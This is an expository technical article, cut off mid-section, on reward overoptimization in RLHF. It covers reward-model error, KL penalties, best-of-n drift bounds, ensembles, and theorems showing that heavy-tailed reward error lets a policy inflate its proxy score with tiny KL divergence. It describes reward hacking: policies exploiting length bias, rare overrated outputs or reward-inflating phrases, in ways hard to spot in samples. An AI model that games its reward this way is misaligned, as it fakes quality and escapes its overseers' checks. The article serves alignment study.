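# KL penalties, early stopping and reward-model ensembles when reward error is heavy-tailed or correlated

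## Learned rewards, reward error and the three standard remedies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which outputs are better. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what a good output is, but most people can pick the better of two. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, used mainly for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which are hard to measure in any other way.

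The reward model imitates human judgment, and it makes mistakes. Optimization pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and past some point the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. The three standard remedies are penalizing the language model for moving far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, stopping the optimization early, and averaging an ensemble of several reward models. All three work well if the mistakes behave like modest random noise. It is much less clear that they work when the mistakes are occasionally enormous, or when they are correlated with quality or with one another.

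### From comparisons to a score

A well-documented summarizer serves as the running example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one, and the published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. For the reward model, the team took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that gives a summary of a given post a single number as its score.

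Getting numbers out of choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two outputs y₁ and y₂, with r the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output)) over the dataset.

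The formula depends only on differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged. This is harmless with a single reward model, because the ranking of summaries of the same post stays the same, but it complicates combining several reward models whose zero points differ.

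There are then two common ways to optimize the language model against the score. Both start from a reference policy, which is the model before reward optimization ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs). Reinforcement learning repeats many rounds in which the model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it needs no further training, but it has to generate n outputs for every answer.

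The approach does work. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

### Reward error and its sources

Call the learned score the proxy reward, U, and the quality it is meant to measure the true utility, V. The reward error X is whatever is left over for a given output:

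U = V + X

The error X is specific to each output, so the same reward model can be right about one summary and badly wrong about another. If X is positive, the reward model overrates the summary.

Length was one source of reward error in the summarizer. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. So the error, X, tends to rise with length. The true quality, V, may also rise up to a point, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and this makes the two hard to separate. After the team controlled for length, people's preference for their model's summaries over the reference summaries fell by about 5%, to roughly 65%, so length explained some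 of the apparent gain but not most of it.

Some reward error comes from limited data. A reward model is trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of outputs, and adding more data improves it slowly. In the summarization work, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

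More data of the same kind would not remove the biases of the people who supply it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of two responses used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen the formatted one 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, holding the rest roughly fixed, and compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models favored the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Across all five features tested (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), they differed from the human majority 39.4% of the time. People judged only 100 pairs per feature, but the comparison suggests that the length problem of 2020 was not limited to one early system.

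Treating V as one number per output is also an idealization, though a useful one. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that such disagreement and the narrow recruitment of crowdworkers make it doubtful that the reward model has a single "ground truth" to match.

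Optimization itself also brings out error. Developers train the reward model on a fixed set of outputs, and the language model moves away from that set as it improves its score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons disagreed much more about the outputs of optimized models. A good test result on familiar outputs is therefore weak evidence about X on the outputs that optimization produces.

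Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried to correct for length bias with a 3-billion-parameter model by subtracting a penalty proportional to response length from the reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. None of these changes occurred in runs without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have redirected the optimization from one flaw to another. This is some reason to want general remedies that do not require a developer to identify every error in advance.

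### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ to a new policy π is the expected log-ratio of their output probabilities, with the expectation taken over outputs of the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], summed over outputs y

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

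Suppose the summarizer can write only two summaries of a post, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy writes each half the time. If training makes it write the long one 90% of the time, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A model that always writes the long summary has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum in this case. If the reference policy wrote the long summary only once in a thousand times, always writing it would give a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. The divergence from always writing one output grows only with the logarithm of how rare that output is under the reference policy.

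A KL penalty subtracts this distance from the reward, so that training maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expectation is over outputs of π, and β sets how much proxy reward must be gained to justify each nat of drift. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(U(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(U(x, y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To show that π* maximizes the objective, we can substitute its formula into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a proof with a Lagrange multiplier. Korbak and colleagues prefer a Bayesian reading, in which the reference policy is a prior and exp(U/β) is the evidence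 that updates it.

Invented values for the two summaries illustrate what this does with a flawed reward. The short summary has true utility 1 and no error, so its proxy reward is 1. The long summary has true utility 0.5, but the reward model overrates it by 1.5, so its proxy reward is 2.

| β | Probability of the long summary | KL (nats) | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
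| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Every loosening of the penalty raises proxy reward and lowers true utility. Because exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), a point of error moves the policy exactly as much as a point of quality. A strong penalty limits the damage here, but it would have limited the improvement in the same way if the long summary had been better.

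Real training only approximates π*. Stiennon and colleagues subtract β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] from the score of each summary, and over many summaries this term averages out to the KL penalty. Others adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by it, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

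### How far best-of-n can drift

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but n itself caps the divergence:

KL(best-of-n ‖ π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 the cap is 1.84 nats, at n = 64 it is 3.17, and at n = 1,000 it is only 5.91. The reward does not appear in the formula because best-of-n uses only the rank of each output. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n draws it has density n · u^(n−1). The cap is the expected logarithm of that density, log n − (n − 1)/n.

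The argument treats outputs as a continuum, so that no two draws coincide. Many papers stated the formula as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is in general only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, like the toy summarizer above. With n = 4, best-of-n sampling returns the higher-scoring output 15 times in 16, so the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the formula's value increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output is very improbable and n is not too large, which is more like a model writing whole paragraphs.

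### What each remedy is for

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model among outputs on which the reward model was accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say its main purpose is to limit the consequences of reward error. The penalty also keeps the model's outputs varied. Without it, the best policy under any reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, and Korbak and colleagues observe that this would happen even with a perfect reward. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty guards against reward error indirectly, because it measures distance from the reference policy, and the comparisons used to train the reward model generally came from other sources too. They add that the model should move away from the reference policy wherever the improvement is real.

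Early stopping ends optimization before the reward model's errors dominate. The case for it rests on an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference diverged from what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. Because the experiment varied the penalty rather than the stopping time, it is better evidence that a peak exists than that a developer can stop at it. Developers can't find the peak from the proxy reward, since that is the quantity in error, so they have to measure V or a stand-in for it, such as a stronger reward model.

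An ensemble is meant to let separate errors cancel. If one reward model overrates a summary by accident and four others do not, averaging their scores reduces the error. Developers train the members from different random starting points, hoping that their errors will differ. But members that learn from the same comparisons are likely to overrate long summaries in the same way, and averaging does not remove an error they share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarizers trained for quality against ensembles still became too verbose.

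Each remedy relies on properties that the error X of a learned reward may not have. The KL penalty works only if X stays moderate on every output that a nearby policy could make more likely, including very rare ones, and if the outputs with high error are not the ones with low quality. Early stopping works only if the true quality V rises for part of training before X dominates, and if there is some way to tell when that period ends. Averaging works only if X differs from one reward model to the next.

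## When reward error behaves like noise

KL penalties, early stopping and reward-model ensembles look most effective when reward error resembles measurement noise. Some of the optimization then selects for error, but true utility still improves. Whether error behaves like noise depends on how often very large errors occur and whether an error's size is related to the output's quality. Both are properties of the distribution of outputs that the reference policy produces for a fixed prompt. V, X and U are random variables over this distribution, and optimization shifts probability among the outputs.

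### Light and heavy tails

The tail function of X gives the probability of an error larger than x:

F̄(x) = P(X > x)

Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential. X is light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, so that F̄(x) ≤ C · e^(−tx) for some positive C and t. Equivalently, E[e^(sX)], the exponential moment of order s, is finite for some s > 0. Exponential moments matter here because the best policy under a KL penalty weights each output by an exponential of its reward. Only the upper tail matters, since optimization selects for outputs that the reward model overrates.

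| Distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) | Chance that a value above 10 exceeds 11 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 and variance 1 | 8 × 10^(−24) | about 10^(−2174) | 0.00003 | light |
| Exponential, F̄(x) = e^(−x) | 5 × 10^(−5) | 4 × 10^(−44) | 0.37 | light |
| Lognormal, e^Z with Z a standard Gaussian | 0.011 | 2 × 10^(−6) | 0.77 | heavy |
| Pareto, F̄(x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1 | 0.001 | 10^(−6) | 0.75 | heavy |

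At x = 10 the exponential and Pareto tails differ by a factor of about 20, and at x = 100 by a factor of about 10^37. The fourth column matters most for what follows. For a Gaussian, the chance of gaining another point falls as x grows. For the exponential it stays at 37%. For the two heavy-tailed distributions it rises towards 100%, reaching 97% by x = 100 for the Pareto.

Papers on the subject also use "subexponential" for a slightly narrower class of heavy-tailed distributions, in which a very large sum of two independent draws is almost always due to one very large draw. Some statisticians use the same word for light-tailed distributions.

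A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its reward error has a largest value and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### Independence, and three meanings of "correlated"

V and X are independent if knowing an output's quality reveals nothing about its error:

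P(V ≤ v and X ≤ x) = P(V ≤ v) · P(X ≤ x), for all v and x

This requires more than zero correlation, or even an average error of zero at every level of quality, because the spread of the errors could still change with quality.

Discussions of reward models use the word "correlated" for three relationships that are easy to confuse.

*Error correlated with true utility* means that corr(X, V) is not zero, so the reward model tends to overrate either better outputs or worse ones. In the toy summarizer the correlation was exactly −1, which is why loosening the penalty always lowered V. Some correlation is only a matter of units. If a reward model's score is half the true utility plus independent noise, X contains −V/2, but doubling the scores removes the correlation. Thomas and Kwa (2023) rescale the proxy this way before their analysis in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*

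Errors are *correlated between reward models* when corr(X₁, X₂) is not zero for two reward models. If the correlation is positive, the models tend to overrate the same outputs, which limits how much error averaging an ensemble can cancel. Correlated errors can also distort experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxy reward models on the judgments of a larger "gold" reward model instead of human labelers. They list substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real use. An error shared by the gold model and the proxy would not appear as a gap between their scores.

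A proxy is *correlated with true utility* if corr(U, V) is high on the reference policy's outputs. Developers check roughly this when they test a reward model on held-out comparisons. Even if V and X are independent, corr(U, V) can be high; it is 0.71 when their variances are equal. A high correlation on ordinary outputs may not hold on other outputs. A review published with Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would not in a world full of lifelike dummies. For this reason, the reviewer thinks it implausible to model the error as independent noise.

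### The Gaussian calculation

Suppose that V and X are independent and both Gaussian. The weight exp(U/β) that the best penalized policy gives each output is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Under independence the joint density of V and X is a product too, so the two factors separate. The new density of V is its old density times exp(V/β), and the new density of X is its old density times exp(X/β), each with its own normalizing constant. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², completing the square gives

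exp(−(v − μ)²/(2σ²)) · exp(v/β) ∝ exp(−(v − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²))

The bell curve slides up by σ²/β and keeps its shape. Therefore

rise in E[V] = var(V)/β

rise in E[X] = var(X)/β

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = (var(V) + var(X)) / (2β²)

The last line holds because the probability ratio between the two policies depends on an output only through U, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the old and new distributions of U. These distributions are Gaussians with the same variance, s² = var(V) + var(X), and means s²/β apart. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s².

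For a given β, the error leaves V unchanged but increases the divergence, because the policy also shifts towards overrated outputs. The following table shows the effect of increasing the error while holding the divergence at 8 nats and the variance of V at 1.

| var(X) | corr(U, V) | β | Rise in U | Rise in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
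| 4 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 8.94 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 12.65 | 1.26 |

With unit variances, U rises by 5.66 and V by 2.83, so half of the measured gain is real. (A perfect reward model would have gained 4 at the same divergence, so the true loss is 29%.) Noisier reward models exaggerate more and deliver less, but the gain in V stays positive in every row, and it keeps growing with further optimization:

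rise in E[V] = corr(U, V) · sd(V) · √(2 · KL)

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues take the name "regressional Goodhart" for this mild version of it from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. The name refers to regression towards the mean: outputs with outstanding scores tend to be good, but also lucky. In their appendix they prove the corresponding identity for a single output with a known score u:

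E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · var(V)/(var(V) + var(X))

When true quality V and the reward error have equal variances, a summary that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better than average. This relationship is exact when both variables are Gaussian, and approximately true when V is Gaussian and the error is confined to a small interval.

Thomas and Kwa explain why true value (V) and error (X) both contribute to a high proxy reward. Gaussian tails fall so fast that a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it, so the most likely way to reach a high total is a moderate amount of each. For a total of 8 with unit variances, the density is proportional to e^(−16) at V = 4, X = 4 and to e^(−32) at V = 0, X = 8, so the even split is almost nine million times as likely. They call a proxy of this kind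 inefficient but "not doomed". They also warn that assuming a normal distribution by default can mislead, because its tails are much lighter than those of most things in the world.

### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems that extend this favorable result to other light-tailed distributions. Theorem 4, which covers the KL penalty, shows that if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the expected true utility of the best penalized policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The formal statement omits the assumption that X and V are independent, which appears in the section heading and the discussion of limitations.

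The printed proof is only a few lines long and skips steps, but the Gaussian calculation already contains a more direct one. Nothing about the separation of V from X depended on the bell curve. Under independence, reweighting by exp(U/β) tilts V by exp(V/β) on its own, whatever the distribution of the error. Write s = 1/β and define

K(s) = log E[e^(sV)], with the expectation over the reference policy's outputs

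Under the new policy, V has mean K′(s) and variance K″(s). The variance is positive, so the mean rises whenever the penalty loosens.

If V has no upper limit, its tilted mean K′(s) rises without limit as s grows. For any level v, outputs at or above v have some positive probability p, so E[e^(sV)] is at least p · e^(sv). Hence K(s)/s is at least v + (log p)/s, which approaches v as s grows. Since K is convex and K(0) = 0, K′(s) is at least K(s)/s, so it eventually exceeds any level below v. If V has a maximum, as it must with finitely many outputs, the same tilting pushes its mean up towards that maximum.

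The argument assumes that a best policy exists, which requires E[e^(U/β)] to be finite. Exponential tails fail this test once β is small enough, even though they count as light. Let V be a standard Gaussian and let X have the exponential distribution from the table. For β above 1, the best policy has

E[V] = 1/β and E[X] = β/(β − 1)

At β = 1.1, the expected error is 11, while V has gained 0.91. As β falls towards 1, the error grows without limit and the gain in V approaches 1. At β = 1 and below, the penalized objective has no maximum. When β is below 1, some policies can make the objective arbitrarily large by increasing the error alone, with no change in V. This requires ever larger divergence from the reference policy, whereas with heavy-tailed error a tiny divergence is enough. The "light-tailed" condition in Theorem 4 is therefore slightly too broad. The result needs finite exponential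 moments of every order for both V and X, which Gaussian and bounded variables have.

In Theorem 6, Kwa and colleagues model optimization as a cutoff: keep only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, then raise t. This is closer in spirit to best-of-n sampling. They assume that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) → 0 as t → ∞

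where F̄ is the tail function of the error. Then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity. V may have any tail at all, including a heavy one.

For any level c, the proof compares poor outputs, with V below c, to good ones, with V above c + 1. A poor output passes the threshold t only if its error exceeds t − c, while a good one can pass with an error of t − c − 1. Under the condition, errors above t − c become ever rarer relative to errors above t − c − 1 as t rises, so the ratio of good outputs to poor ones above the threshold grows without limit. Because error is independent of V, the poor outputs that still pass don't get worse on average, so the expected V of everything above the threshold eventually exceeds c.

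The fourth column of the table of tails lists the ratio in the condition. It goes to zero for the Gaussian but stays at 0.37 for the exponential, so Theorem 6 also excludes exponential error. This exclusion is necessary because, with Gaussian V and exponential error, raising the threshold only lifts the mean of V towards 1, the same ceiling as under the KL penalty.

The condition also excludes tails that fall in large jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up to Thomas and Kwa's post, points out that the mean of V may then not converge as the threshold rises. If errors take only widely spaced values, outputs of ordinary quality can pass a threshold just below one of those values because of their error, but passing a somewhat higher threshold requires real quality again.

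Independence gives some protection even when the error is heavy-tailed. The follow-up post proves that selecting for high U never leaves the expected V below its starting point if V and the error X are independent. Hold the error fixed at some value x. Then U > t means V > t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V can't lower their average. This is true for each x, so it is true overall. So under independence, the tail of the error determines how much optimization gains, and the worst outcome is no gain. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* does not look for cases where true utility falls without limit because, as its authors say in the comments, their assumptions rule them out. Earlier work had already shown that optimizing for one goal can damage another, and they wanted to know whether things could go wrong even with independent error.

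### How well the noise model fits

The theorems describe limits, but Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling at finite n. They drew V and the error independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and raised n from 1 to 65,536 with 100 trials at each step. With Gaussian error, V increased over the whole range. The regression identity predicts this when V is Gaussian too, since var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)) is 4/5 and four fifths of any gain in the score is therefore a gain in V.

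The noise model only partly describes learned reward models. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy's scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, as the Gaussian formula predicts, although a straight line did not extrapolate well. They interpreted the part of the gap between proxy and gold scores that was already present in the initial slopes as regressional Goodhart. One reader of Gao's online summary doubted that different Goodhart effects separate so neatly. A reply on the team's behalf partly agreed, saying that noise that meets the identity's assumptions can be separated cleanly, but the rest is less clear-cut.

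If independent Gaussian noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. In the experiments, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or some other effect is involved. They mainly suspect that the proxy's scores become less informative as the outputs move away from its training data.

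## Why heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its expected score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small. Increasing the penalty coefficient doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove the result for language models and show that true utility can stay at the reference policy's level as the score rises, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

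The failure comes from the way KL divergence weighs rare outputs. Take a policy that copies the reference policy, except that with a small frequency α it produces something from a rare, high-scoring group of outputs. Suppose the group has probability q under the reference policy, with q much smaller than α, and its members score about u points above average. Then

rise in expected reward ≈ α · u

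KL divergence ≈ α · log(α/q), which is less than α · log(1/q)

Each nat therefore adds at least u/log(1/q) points of reward. If rewards are Gaussian with unit variance, log(1/q) is about u²/2, so each point requires more nats as u increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows linearly with u, and a point requires up to one nat however extreme the output. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than u, so the number of nats needed per point falls towards zero.

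### Theorem 1 and a worked example

Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Theorem 1 states that for any M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε.

For the proof, shift Q so that its mean is zero, and pick a number c larger than M and a threshold t larger than c. Let F̄ be the tail function of Q. To build P, raise the total probability of values above t from F̄(t) to c/t, multiplying all of them by the same factor, and scale everything else down evenly. This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from values that average less than zero to values above t, so the mean rises by more than

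(c/t − F̄(t)) · t = c − t · F̄(t)

Because Q has a finite mean, t · F̄(t) goes to zero as t grows, and the rise is at least about c. The ratio between P and Q takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, so

KL(P ‖ Q) = (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))] + (c/t) · log[(c/t)/F̄(t)]

The first term goes to zero. The second is less than (c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)). If the tail is heavy, then for any a > 0, F̄(t) exceeds e^(−a·t) once t is large enough, so log(1/F̄(t)) is less than a·t and the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the second term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

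The following table works this out for the Pareto distribution with tail x^(−3), taking c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6) | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−12) | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

The rise is 15 instead of 10 because Pareto values above t average 1.5t. With unit Gaussian error, the same rise requires a KL divergence of about 112 nats (15²/2).

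The mean can also grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution by raising the probability above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. For the Pareto distribution at t = 10^10, raising it to t^(−0.8) increases the mean by 150 with a divergence of 0.0000005 nats. The result does not depend on a power law. With the lognormal distribution, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the mean rises by about 11 with a divergence of 0.0009 nats.

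In the last row of the table, the new policy produces an extreme output once in 100,000 attempts, so someone who reads 1,000 of its outputs has a 1% chance of seeing one. The forum post that first presented the theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024), describes this as troubling because it could be hard to tell from a policy's outputs whether it differs from the reference policy at all.

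Financial mathematicians met the same problem earlier. A risk manager can allow for mistakes in a model of losses by computing the highest expected loss among all models within a given divergence of it. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives formulas for this calculation and for a version with a penalty. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that around a lognormal, Pareto or heavy-tailed Weibull model, any KL limit above zero allows alternatives with an infinite expected loss. For example, a Pareto distribution with tail x^(−1) has an infinite mean, yet its divergence from the one with tail x^(−3) is only 0.90 nats. Mixing 1% of the first into the second gives a distribution whose mean is still infinite but whose divergence from the second is at most 0.009 nats. This worst case is overly pessimistic for a risk manager, but the RLHF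 objective rewards a policy for reaching it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to how people use language models. A selection rule takes n values drawn from a distribution with tail exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. It keeps the largest with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the mutual information between the choice and the values (itself a KL divergence) stays bounded, while the expected kept value grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1). A language model that used best-of-n sampling with probability c/log n, and ordinary sampling otherwise, would behave the same way, and its divergence from the reference policy would stay below c nats.

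### Why no coefficient helps

The penalized objective reaches its highest value, β · log Z, at the best policy π*. Written out, this is

β · log E[exp(U/β)], with the expectation over the reference policy's outputs

If U is heavy-tailed, E[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every β. For any score u, it is at least e^(u/β) · P(U > u), and by the definition of a heavy tail this product grows without limit as u rises. The formula for π* then fails, because it divides by E[exp(U/β)]. The objective has no upper bound, because if we allow only outputs that score at most u, the formula works and the best value it gives grows without limit as u rises.

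With the exponential error of the previous section, a best policy exists whenever β is above 1. With heavy-tailed error, no β is large enough to guarantee one. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty for the policy in the last row of the Pareto table is only 0.3 points, against a gain of 15. A hard limit on KL also fails, because Theorem 1 holds for any ε. Adjusting β during training to hold the divergence at a target fails too.

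### From distributions to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text and that choosing a token does nothing except add it to the text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary RLHF.

The proof raises the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor, and lowers the probability of every other output by the same factor. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions of outputs equals the divergence between their distributions of scores, which can be made arbitrarily small by Theorem 1. A next-token policy can generate the new distribution by choosing each token with its conditional probability under that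 distribution, given the text so far. Multiplying these conditional probabilities along an output gives the output's new probability.

Some language-model policy therefore has an expected reward above M and a divergence below ε. The proof allows any assignment of next-token probabilities, but a network with a fixed number of parameters might not be able to represent the required one.

### What happens to true utility

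A small KL divergence still constrains anything light-tailed. Theorem 2 states that if V is light-tailed and the divergence is bounded, the expected value of V is bounded too, and it returns to the reference level as the divergence goes to zero. The expression for the best penalized value gives a short derivation. Apply it to V in place of U, with 1/s in place of β. No policy can do better than the best value, so every policy at divergence d satisfies

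E[V] ≤ (log E[e^(sV)] + d)/s

where the expectation on the right is over the reference policy's outputs. A light tail guarantees that the right side is finite for some positive s. As d shrinks, smaller values of s bring the bound down to the reference policy's average. For a Gaussian V, the best choice of s gives

rise in E[V] ≤ sd(V) · √(2d)

The KL divergence in the Pareto example is 0.0003 nats, so V can rise by at most about 0.024 standard deviations, while the proxy reward rises by 15 points.

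Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. If true utility V is light-tailed and reward error makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero while their expected proxy reward goes to infinity. Their expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. The corollary gives only an upper bound on this value because its definition of a light tail concerns high values of V. Applying the same bound to −V gives a lower bound if very bad outputs are also exponentially rare. If they are not, a policy with a tiny divergence could have far lower true utility than the reference policy.

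One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up where one started is not "catastrophic". The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a second task loses its ability at the first. They added that alignment training that leaves a model no better aligned than before is already a bad outcome for the developer.

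### When the number of outputs is finite

A real language model has finitely many outputs, so E[exp(U/β)] is finite and some policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective. Depending on β, that policy may still exploit extreme outputs.

Suppose that one output has probability q under the reference policy and scores Δ points more than all the others, which score the same. The best policy multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β), so its new frequency α satisfies

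α/(1 − α) = exp(Δ/β) · q/(1 − q)

For a rare output, α reaches one half when Δ is about β · log(1/q). The output is therefore worth exploiting only if

Δ > β · log(1/q), roughly

The right side is the penalty for producing the output every time. The best policy changes abruptly as the excess passes this value. With β = 0.1 and q = 10^(−12), the critical excess is 2.8 points. The best policy produces the output 1% of the time at an excess of 2.3 points and more than 99% of the time at 3.3.

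The condition also applies to a group of outputs with total probability q, which makes some errors much easier to exploit than others. A specific text of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/20, has a log(1/q) of about 300 nats, so at β = 0.1 it would need an excess of 30 points. If a phrase inflates the reward wherever it appears, and one output in a billion contains it, log(1/q) is only 21 nats and the critical excess is 2.1 points.

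Error is heavy-tailed here if some outputs meet the condition at every β. If scores have a maximum, a large enough β prevents exploitation. If the reward follows the Pareto distribution up to some maximum, exploitation becomes worthwhile at scores of about 150 when β = 10 and about 2,300 when β = 100. A reward model whose scores stop at 1,000 would then be exploitable at β = 10 but not at β = 100. However, setting β to 100 would also suppress real improvements worth less than 100 points per nat.

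### The same failure without a KL term

Theorem 5 replaces the KL penalty with the same rising cutoff t as Theorem 6. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, that X is subexponential, and that for some p > 1

t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

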